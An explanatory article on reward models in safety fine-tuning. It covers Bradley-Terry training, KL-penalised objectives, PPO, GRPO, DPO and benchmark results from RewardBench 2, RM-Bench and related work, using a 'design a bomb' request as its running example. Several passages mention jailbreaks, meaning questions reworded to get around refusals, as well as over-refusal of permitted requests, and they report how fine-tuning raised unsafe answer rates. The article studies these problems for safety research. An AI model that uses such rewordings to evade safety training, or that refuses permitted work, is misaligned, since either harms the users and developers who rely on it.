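# Can reward models tell harmful answers from harmless ones in safety fine-tuning?

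## How reward models are used in safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, in which developers train the model to withhold answers that would help someone do harm. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and instruction fine-tuning, in which it learns from examples to follow instructions. After these two stages, the model will attempt almost any task it can do, as Jain, Lubana and colleagues point out in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024).

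Many developers do this stage with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers that the model has written, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and a completion (one full answer to that prompt) and outputs a single number, the score. A learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. Engineers call this first model the policy, a reinforcement learning term unrelated to written rules.

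RLHF is now one part of a longer process. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it alongside instruction fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic. No such program can check whether an answer about explosives is harmless, so for safety the score usually has to come from another model.

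### Two requests, from sampling to update

Jain and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two requests, "Design a bomb" and "Provide the history of bombs". Both mention bombs, but the model should decline the first because it is dangerous and answer the second because it is an ordinary history question.

The process begins by sampling several completions for each prompt, which can differ because a language model picks each word with some randomness. For example, an instruction-tuned model asked ten times for a bomb design might produce eight designs and two refusals. If asked for the history of bombs, the same model might usually answer but occasionally refuse because the prompt contains the word "bomb".

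People then compare the completions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine completions at a time. Ranking nine completions yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected completion. What the reward model learns about harm depends heavily on the labelers' instructions. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. They asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Labelers following the training instructions could easily rank a competent bomb design above a refusal. For safety fine-tuning, labelers need content rules, a developer's written statement of what the model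 may and may not provide.

To build the reward model, developers usually start from a copy of the instruction-tuned model and replace the final layer, which chooses the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number. They then train this network on the labelled pairs.

In the last step, the policy writes new completions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring completions more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human labels. If the reward model scores a bomb design above a refusal, this step makes bomb designs more common, and no labeler reads the completions while it runs.

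### What the reward model learns from a pair

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, a statistical model that turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two completions, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

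where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

with $y_c$ the completion that the labeler chose and $y_r$ the one the labeler rejected.

Suppose the refusal of the bomb request scores 2 and the bomb design scores −1, so the margin (the difference between the scores) is 3. The model then gives a probability of about 95% that a labeler prefers the refusal, and the loss is about 0.05. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 50% and the loss 0.69. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 3.05, and training would adjust the model strongly to reverse them.

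This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so scores of 102 and 99 give the same result as 2 and −1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that if two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Training therefore never sets a common scale across prompts. A reward model could score a bomb design 5 and an excellent history of bombs −2 and still rank the answers to each prompt correctly, as long as refusing the bomb request scored above 5 and refusing the history question scored below −2. Ouyang and colleagues did shift their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, but they used one shift for the whole model, so scores still can't be compared across prompts or read as a measure of danger.

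The standard loss also ignores how severe the harm is. A labeler may find one answer slightly rude and another lethal, but each is recorded only as the rejected answer in its pair. Lambert reports that Meta's Llama 2 team added a term for the strength of the preference, and that the Llama 3 team removed it after its benefit shrank with scale.

### The objective, and the penalty for moving away

An algorithm that did nothing but chase the score would soon carry the policy into strange text that the reward model has never met. Developers therefore add a penalty. Rafailov and colleagues write the usual objective as

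$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for differing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also preserves some variety in the answers. It has been part of the method since the method was first used on language models, and it appears in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

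This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes each completion's original probability, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For two completions $a$ and $b$ that means

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}.$$

For the model that designs a bomb eight times in ten and refuses twice, we can treat each kind of answer as a single completion. With $\beta = 1$ and a margin of 3 in favour of refusal, the best policy refuses about 83% of the time. With a margin of 3 in favour of the bomb design, it refuses about 1% of the time. A reward model that scores the refusal only 0.5 higher would pass any test of ordering, but the best policy would still design a bomb about 71% of the time.

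In practice $\beta$ is much smaller than 1. In *RewardBench 2*, a paper presenting a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 0.05 in their training runs. With that value, even a margin of 0.5 would make refusal nearly certain at the optimum. But a real run takes a limited number of steps towards the optimum, and small differences in score can slow progress. A weak penalty also magnifies the reward model's errors.

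### Four ways of using preferences

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, the reward model scores every new completion. PPO then raises the probability of completions that scored higher than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored lower. The expected score comes from a value model, another large network that learns to predict the score during the run. PPO also limits how much credit the policy can gain from any one update, which keeps training stable.

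Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, removes the value model. The policy writes a group of completions to one prompt, and the reward model scores each. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a completion counts as good if it scores above the average. This suits a reward model trained on comparisons, since such a model has learned only the differences between completions to the same prompt. DeepSeek later used GRPO for general training too, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

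Comparing each score with the group average can also reinforce harmful answers. If every completion in the group is a bomb design and their scores differ, some designs score above the average and the update makes them more likely. Even if the reward model would rate a refusal far higher, that doesn't affect the update when the group contains no refusal.

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N completions, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The selection itself doesn't change the policy's weights. Developers can do this when a user asks a question, or they can do it in advance and fine-tune the policy on the winners, which is called rejection sampling. The reward model can only pick from the completions it receives. If a policy responds to a request for a bomb design by producing one 80% of the time and refusing otherwise, a batch of four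 completions contains no refusal in about 41% of cases, and then even a perfect reward model selects a bomb design. With sixteen completions, the figure drops below 3%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above so that the score appears as a function of the policy, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss:

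$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO scores a completion by how much the policy's probability of producing it has changed during training, so it needs no separate reward model. However, developers often use a reward model or another language model to decide which completion in each training pair is better. In its basic form, DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO and GRPO score new completions that the policy generates as it changes.

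### The answers that need ranking

Real completions vary more than the two answers to the bomb request considered so far, and four kinds matter for safety. Harmful compliance gives real help towards harm. A bare refusal declines and adds nothing. Safe partial help leaves out the dangerous part and offers whatever the content rules allow. Full help answers an allowed request completely.

| Kind of answer | "Design a bomb" | "Provide the history of bombs" |
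|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | A working design | A history with usable building instructions in it |
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | The same sentence |
| Safe partial help | Declines, explains the danger and the law, offers a related safe topic | A vague outline that skips all technical development |
| Full help | Does not exist, since the rules forbid the request | A complete account without building instructions |

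For the dangerous request, most developers would want safe partial help ranked first, the bare refusal close behind, and harmful compliance far below both. For the history question, full help should rank first, followed by the vague outline, the bare refusal, and finally harmful compliance. The bare refusal ranks below the vague outline because it is an over-refusal, which means it declines a request that the content rules allow.

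A reward model should score a refusal above a compliant answer when the request is dangerous, and below it when the request is harmless. A model that has simply learned to favor apologetic wording gets the dangerous request right and the harmless one wrong. Training data containing only dangerous requests could not reveal this error, because the refusal would be the preferred response in every pair.

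Which requests a model should refuse depends on the content rules chosen. In one safety example from *RewardBench 2*, the user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The benchmark counts a refusal that warns of infection and scarring as correct and three sets of building instructions as wrong. Many people would allow that request, and under their content rules the same refusal would be an over-refusal.

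### Kinds of scorer

Developers train a general-purpose reward model on broad preference data and offer it for use with any policy. The model gives each answer a single score that combines accuracy, style, helpfulness and harm, so a high score doesn't show which of these produced it. The next section examines whether such models score harmful answers below harmless ones reliably enough for safety fine-tuning.

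A safety reward model scores only harmlessness. Its labelers choose the less harmful of two completions, regardless of their other merits. If higher scores mean more harm, the model is usually called a cost model. Harmlessness alone gives no basis for scoring a full answer to the history question above a bare refusal, since both are harmless. Developers therefore combine the safety reward model with one that scores helpfulness, as Meta did for Llama 2.

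Guard classifiers label a text as safe or unsafe. They learn from individually labelled prompts or completions, whereas a Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs, so a classifier's output is meant to have the same meaning across prompts. Developers can therefore block everything above a given probability of harm. However, the label doesn't distinguish between safe answers that differ in usefulness. A bare refusal, a vague outline and a full history of bombs should all be labelled "safe", so training a policy on that label alone would not favour the useful answer.

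A language-model judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade a completion against a question or rubric. In the common form Lambert describes, the judge is given the user's question and two completions, is told to ignore their order and length, and returns a verdict. A developer who changes the content rules can quickly rewrite the judge's instructions, while a reward model would need new comparisons and another training run. Lambert adds that judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks built to test such grading. The gap looks narrow, at least on overall scores. In Malik and colleagues' ranking, a conventional reward model came first with 84.1%, and judges came second and third with 82.1% and 80.5%.

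## What it means to separate harmful from harmless, and how general-purpose models score

Bradley-Terry training teaches a reward model to rank two answers to the same prompt, and most published tests check the same skill on new prompts. Some jobs, such as filtering a dataset or blocking dangerous answers, require more than ranking, so a model can do well on a standard benchmark and still be unsuitable for them.

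### Measures of separation

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. In a safety test, each pair holds a safe answer $y_s$ and a harmful answer $y_h$ to one prompt. Over $n$ pairs,

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{s,i}) > r(x_i,y_{h,i})\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random scoring gets 50%.

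One-in-four accuracy is stricter than accuracy on individual comparisons. Each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the model is correct only if it scores the right answer above all three. Random scoring gets 25%. The two measures don't convert exactly, because a model that fails on a prompt may have scored one, two or all three wrong answers above the right one. A one-in-four accuracy of 90% means that between 90% and 96.7% of the individual comparisons were correct.

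Both measures only compare answers to the same prompt. A developer who wants to block harmful answers, or remove them from a training set, needs one cut-off score that works for every prompt. Threshold accuracy is the share of answers that fall on the correct side of such a cut-off, with harmless answers above it and harmful ones below. It can be poor even when pairwise accuracy is perfect, because a harmful answer to one prompt can score higher than a harmless answer to another.

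| | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt B | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The safe answer scores higher both times, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the cut-off must be above 1.0 to block the harmful answer to A and below −1.0 to pass the safe answer to B, so no single cut-off can do both. The best cut-offs classify three of the four answers correctly. At 1.5 the filter wrongly blocks the safe answer to B, and at −1.5 it wrongly passes the harmful answer to A. At zero, where many people would start, it makes both mistakes.

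This happens because Bradley-Terry training lets a model add an arbitrary amount to all its scores for one prompt. If we subtract 1.5 from the scores for A and add 1.5 to the scores for B, a cut-off at zero separates the harmful answers from the harmless ones perfectly. These offsets don't affect GRPO or best-of-N selection, which compare only answers to the same prompt. But a filter in a deployed product usually has to score a single answer to a single prompt, with no other answers for comparison.

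The margin is 1.0 for both prompts, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 73% probability that a labeler prefers the safe answer. Calibration is how well such probabilities match labelers' choices. If labelers choose the safe answer in about 73 of every 100 pairs with this margin, the model is well calibrated. If they choose it in 99 of 100, the model is underconfident, whatever its accuracy. Multiplying every score by five would preserve each ordering but raise the margin to 5 and the implied probability to 99.3%. In PPO with a fixed penalty $\beta$, this would act like cutting $\beta$ to a fifth. In GRPO it would largely cancel out, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

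Few safety tests report anything except accuracy. The safety score in RewardBench 2 ignores margins, the gaps between the scores a model gives to different answers. Malik and colleagues use margins in only one part of the benchmark, where questions have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) is an exception among safety tests because it reports separate results for ordering and for calibration error. Its reward model takes the content rules as input along with the prompt and the answer, and it was better than the alternatives at picking the less severe of two violations. However, most of the test pairs were made by the same procedure as the severity-ordered training pairs, and the paper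 does not claim that the result holds for pairs made differently.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A scorer that always ranks the refusal first gets 100% on prompts that a model should refuse and 0% on prompts that a model should answer. On a test that mixes the two kinds, its overall accuracy equals the share of prompts that a model should refuse, so it gets 80% if that share is four in five and 50% if it is half.

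For this reason, a useful test reports accuracy separately for prompts that the content rules forbid and prompts that they allow. Checking why annotators preferred an answer is also useful. For one of its test sets, *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* keeps only the pairs in which annotators preferred an answer because it was safer, and drops those in which they preferred it because it didn't refuse.

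A language model's combined safety score can hide which kind of error it makes. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two models in English and eleven other languages. One refused 94.0% of harmful requests in English but only 74.0% in Turkish. The other refused harmful requests at a fairly stable rate across languages, but its refusal rate for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Both models got worse outside English, but the first would need to refuse more harmful requests, while the second would need to refuse fewer harmless ones.

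These results concern policies, and translation might affect a reward model's ranking of answers more or less than it affects a policy. But they suggest that an English test score is weak evidence of performance in other languages. Reward models have their own multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, which Malik and colleagues describe as a translated extension of the original RewardBench.

### The safety test in RewardBench 2

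RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, of which 450 test safety. Malik and colleagues drew these 450 from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline or only partly fulfil. They left out four CoCoNot categories because developers still disagree about the right behaviour: subjective matters, underspecified questions, requests that treat the model as a person, and requests for a kind of output the model can't produce. GPT-4o graded the candidate answers against a rubric for each kind of request, and people then checked every example.

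Each prompt has one answer that doesn't comply and three that do. Compliant answers were harder to obtain because nearly all recent models properly declined these requests. The team therefore sampled from twelve models of widely varying ability, including one chosen for its low safety, and used system prompts to make models comply when ordinary sampling produced too few compliant answers.

The best general-purpose reward models do very well on this test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the overall ranking, scored 96.7%, or 435 prompts out of 450. An older, larger Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, got one more prompt right. Of the 21 top models in the published table, 17 scored above 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored lowest at 88.1%, though it may have lost some points because the providers' safety filters intercepted requests. For comparison, the best score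 in the table for following precise instructions is 66.3%.

Small differences between top scores mean little, because with 450 prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.7 percentage points either way at a score of 96.7%. A few labels are also doubtful. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six items in the safety part, fewer than in any other part it reviews. In one, a user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The benchmark's right answer is a refusal on copyright grounds, and one of its wrong answers is a short piece of fan fiction. A reward model that scores the fan fiction higher loses credit for what many people would consider good judgement.

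The larger limitation is that the right answer in this test is the one that doesn't comply, so the always-refuse scorer from the previous example would get close to full marks. A score of 96.7% is good evidence that a reward model scores refusals above compliance when the request calls for refusal, but almost no evidence about over-refusal.

The wrong answers may also be unusually easy to spot. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with natural errors than with errors a model was told to make. That result covers only factual errors, but many of the harmful answers in the safety part also came from models told to misbehave. A policy late in safety fine-tuning is more likely to write a careful answer with one dangerous detail than a set of openly harmful instructions.

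The leaders aren't typical either. Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models of their own, so we can see how much the safety score depends on ordinary training choices. They used the Tulu mix, which has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix, which has 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets. The safety scores of the best model for each combination were as follows.

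| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 78.4 | 83.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 |

Switching from the Tulu to the Skywork data raised safety accuracy by 5 to 9 points for every starting model tested with both. It also lowered factuality by 8 to 13 points, so a developer who cared most about factual accuracy might reasonably have picked the Tulu data despite its lower safety accuracy. Training settings mattered more. With the instruction-tuned Tulu model and the Tulu data held fixed, safety accuracy ranged from 64.9% to 82.2% depending on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

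Further training on general preferences can also weaken a model's ability to judge safety. *VERA* (2026) adapts language-model judges using general judgments and user votes from a public chatbot arena, with no safety objective. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 fell from 81.43% to 50.36% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.09% to 57.29% for the 14-billion-parameter judge, while both improved on the other five parts.

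### Style changes and other safety tests

A reward model might rank answers correctly because it detects harm, or because the safe answers in the test happen to look better. *RM-Bench* (2024) was the first large attempt to separate these explanations by varying style. The benchmark has 1,327 cases in chat, code, mathematics and safety, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), and each case has a right and a wrong answer, both written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The right answer is more elaborate in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in hard ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists two groups of safety cases, safety refusal and safety response, so the benchmark can detect a scorer that always favours refusals.

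When style favoured the wrong answer, even the strongest of the nearly 40 reward models in *RM-Bench* struggled to beat random scoring, which gets 50% because the benchmark uses pairs of answers. Newer models do better, though not all of them. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprints RM-Bench scores that cover six of the models in the RewardBench 2 table.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, safety | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard |
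|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.9 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 94.0 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 93.1 | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 92.2 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |

The first two models' scores differ by one prompt on the safety test and by 44 points on hard comparisons, so a high safety score on RewardBench 2 doesn't imply resistance to style in general. These RM-Bench figures pool all four subjects, so they don't show whether style overturns safety judgements in particular. Most of the errors caused by style may well be in mathematics and code, since two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ by a single digit, while a refusal and a bomb design have almost nothing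 in common.

Scores are much lower on some other safety tests. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports results for six judges of about 7 billion parameters, two of them ordinary language models and four trained to evaluate answers. They scored 63.5% to 80.4% on safety pairs from the RMB benchmark, and 45.3% to 68.2% on a version in which the best answer must beat several others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators marked the safer of two answers, they scored 56.8% to 68.0%, not far above chance.

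Several things could explain the gap. These judges are small, and they write out a verdict, whereas the Skywork models compute a score. A language model produced the preference labels in RMB, so part of the shortfall may be disagreement with that model rather than error. The pairs are probably also harder. When people compare two answers for safety, both may be somewhat harmful or both fairly safe, and being able to tell a refusal from a set of instructions doesn't help a judge choose between them.

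### The reformatting experiment

*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the harshest assessment of general-purpose reward models, calling them "fundamentally unreliable". However, its evidence does not test whether they can separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

A known problem with safety fine-tuning is that a model can lose some of its effect when a developer later trains it on ordinary data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three safety-tuned models (Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2) on four harmless datasets covering medicine, Python code, science and Singaporean culture, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful questions. For Llama-3, training on the medical data raised the rate of unsafe answers from 4.44% to 15.34%. When the questions were reworded to get around refusals, the rate rose from 36.70% to 95.82%.

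The cultural dataset did less damage, and Li and colleagues suspected this was partly because its answers were itemised in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. They had another language model rewrite the answers in the other three datasets in that style without changing their meaning. After training on the rewritten medical data, Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 4.50% of the plain questions and 70.28% of the reworded ones. Across the three models, the rewritten data lowered the unsafe rate in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was Qwen2 after training on Python code, where the rate for plain questions rose from 3.22% to 5.72%.

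Five open reward models then scored the original and rewritten answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored higher after rewriting.

| Reward model | Medicine | Python | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkGemma | 40 | 19 | 48 |
| SkyworkLlama | 37 | 39 | 59 |
| URM | 14 | 8 | 36 |
| QRM | 22 | 12 | 54 |
| InternLM2 | 92 | 97 | 49 |

On the medical and Python data, four of the five reward models gave most of the rewritten answers lower scores, although those answers produced safer models. InternLM2 gave most of them higher scores. On the science data, most of the reward models split almost evenly. InternLM2 scored lowest of the five on the original RewardBench. Li and colleagues suspect that the other four have overfitted to that benchmark, but they leave testing this to later work.

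None of these pairs contains a harmful answer. A medical explanation is as harmless in a list as in a paragraph. The experiment therefore measures whether a reward model's score predicts how training on an answer will change a model's refusals, not whether the reward model scores harmful answers below harmless ones. No reward model learns to predict that change from preference pairs. The experiment also doesn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that reward models can't identify the data that people prefer, because they infer the preference from the safety of the fine-tuned model. A reader with a medical question has no reason to prefer the format that better preserves a model's refusals.

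Another experiment in the same paper was more favorable to reward models. Li and colleagues ranked the medical data by score and fine-tuned Llama-3 on either the 4,000 highest-scoring or the 4,000 lowest-scoring examples. With all five reward models, the high-scoring examples produced the safer model. The size of the safety difference varied by reward model, and the five often gave different examples the highest scores.

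The study matters for developers who use reward models to choose training data, as in rejection sampling. When they pick the higher-scoring version of an answer, they may pick the one that does more damage to existing safety training, and they won't know until after the training run. The study is weak evidence about whether reward models can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Models from four of the five families (all except InternLM2) appear in the RewardBench 2 table with safety scores above 90%.

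### An off-the-shelf reward model in a full training run

Benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy keeps writing new ones. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a team at Amazon used a public reward model. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. The last was RLHF, with rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scores 94.0% on the safety part of RewardBench 2. The team added this stage partly because no earlier one explicitly checked the final answer for harmful content.

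To choose prompts, they ran the reward model on three public datasets of human preferences. One was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which people compared assistant answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. Removing empty and broken entries left 75,815 pairs from that dataset. The average scores were as follows.

| Dataset | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
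| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

On average, the reward model scores the answers that HH-RLHF labelers preferred about 4 points above the ones they rejected. But the preferred answers still have a negative average score, about 16 points below that of the answers people rejected in the Arena data. The two-prompt example showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. A cut-off at zero would discard the typical preferred answer in HH-RLHF and keep the typical rejected answer in the other two datasets. Chang and colleagues warn against comparing the datasets because their scores have no common zero.

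Pairwise accuracy can't be calculated from the average difference, and the paper doesn't report it. The average would be 4.18 if the preferred answer won every pair by that amount, but also if it won 60% of pairs by 10 points and lost the other 40% by about 4.5. HH-RLHF also mixes comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, so the average doesn't measure safety alone.

The training results are another reason not to trust such averages. HelpSteer3 had the largest gap between preferred and rejected answers, so it looked like the data the reward model handled best. But when Chang and colleagues trained on its prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They concluded that the reward model couldn't reliably score the policy's new answers to those prompts. They also ruled out prompts with complex instructions or tool use, and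 settled on the filtered HH-RLHF prompts.

The final run used GRPO with a penalty on long answers that applied only when the raw score was positive. This makes the position of zero matter again, since one long answer could be penalized and an equally long answer to another prompt spared merely because the reward model's scores run lower on the second prompt.

The run raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts graded by a language-model judge, from 83.06% to 89.05% for hard prompts and from 38.56% to 52.97% for creative writing. Other monitored abilities moved by at most 1.3 points. The evaluation covers instruction following, reasoning, coding, search and tool use, but not harmful compliance or over-refusal. The effect of this stage on safety is therefore unreported, even though harmlessness was one of its stated aims, so Rufus-Air doesn't show whether general-purpose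 reward models succeed or fail in safety fine-tuning.

### How far the charge of frequent failure holds

When a request plainly calls for refusal and the choice is between declining and complying, the leading public general-purpose reward models are right more than nine times in ten, and the best are right about 97% of the time against three wrong answers at once. People who work on safety fine-tuning often say that such models fail to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, but this is out of date for the simplest case. Even with the best models, a run with 10,000 dangerous prompts would include about 330 where some harmful answer outranks the safe one.

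The criticism is fair for cut-offs, and better data of the usual kind won't fix the problem. It also holds for many models below the top of the rankings. A developer who trains a reward model on general preferences without checking safety separately could end up with one that scores 97% or one that scores 65%.

It is less clear how well reward models handle over-refusal and subtle harm. The highest scores come from a test that barely measures over-refusal, and the low scores on RMB and PKU-SafeRLHF come from small judge models. I don't think either set of scores shows how well a leading reward model would judge a carefully worded answer that contains one dangerous paragraph.

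A general-purpose reward model also learns the content rules its labelers followed, so its accuracy under those rules is of little use to a developer with different rules about, for example, tattoo guns. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) tested whether reward models can change their ranking of the same answers when given a new principle in plain language, and found that existing models adapted poorly. The principles concern qualities such as structure and tone, not danger, so the result is only suggestive for safety.

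High accuracy on fixed answers doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a policy well. Malik and colleagues found that top models on their benchmark often did little to improve a policy in PPO. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) offers a more direct comparison for safety, training a reasoning model on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. One version used a general-purpose reward model with good RewardBench results for every prompt. The other kept that model for harmless and ambiguous prompts, but scored answers to harmful prompts with a moderation classifier. The split version achieved a better balance between safety and unnecessary refusal. The general-purpose model may well have ranked answers to most of the harmful prompts correctly, but it was still the worse choice for training on them. It was more useful for judging whether the policy had helped with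 requests that deserved an answer.

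## Helpfulness and harmlessness as competing targets

When people compare two answers to an ordinary question, they usually prefer the one that is complete and specific and does what the user asked. For example, a history of bombs is more useful with names, dates and causes than as a vague outline. A reward model trained on many such comparisons learns to score these features highly. But when a user asks for a working bomb design, the harmful answer has these features and a refusal doesn't, even though the refusal is the better answer.

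A reward model can in principle handle these competing targets, because it scores each answer together with its prompt. But it needs enough comparisons on dangerous prompts, labelers who prefer the safe answer in those comparisons, and the ability to distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only sound alarming.

### How mixed judgements become one score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a labeler's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The labeler's instructions are one example, since the input to a reward model trained on HH-RLHF doesn't include whether the labeler was asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

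They prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. Up to a constant that doesn't affect the order, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that labelers prefer it to each of the other answers:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

Suppose labelers compare three answers to the bomb request: a working design, a bare refusal, and safe partial help. Labelers judging helpfulness rank the design first, partial help second and the refusal last. Labelers judging harmlessness rank partial help first, the refusal second and the design last. If 40% of the comparisons are about helpfulness, the design beats each alternative 40% of the time. The refusal beats the design 60% of the time but never beats partial help. The Borda counts (average win rates against the other two answers) are then 0.8 for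 partial help, 0.4 for the design and 0.3 for the refusal.

The reward model would therefore score the bomb design above the refusal, even though labelers preferred the refusal in 60% of direct comparisons between the two. In this example, the bomb design scores higher than the refusal when helpfulness comparisons make up more than a third of the data, and higher than partial help when they make up more than two thirds.

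Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares learns the average rating, so one group's extremely low rating can outweigh another group's mild approval. Pairwise comparisons don't allow this, because they don't record severity.

The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, and hidden labeler instructions. In practice, the prompt reveals much about those instructions, since people judging harmlessness mostly see dangerous conversations, so the reward model can often guess which standard applies. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, exploit cases where it guesses badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. They propose predicting a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range is wide where the two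 standards disagree, and a cautious developer can use its lower end. In their experiments, this greatly reduced how often the model preferred the jailbroken answer.

### Anthropic's early experiments

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured the conflict directly while building the data behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers either asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers, or tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. The core dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

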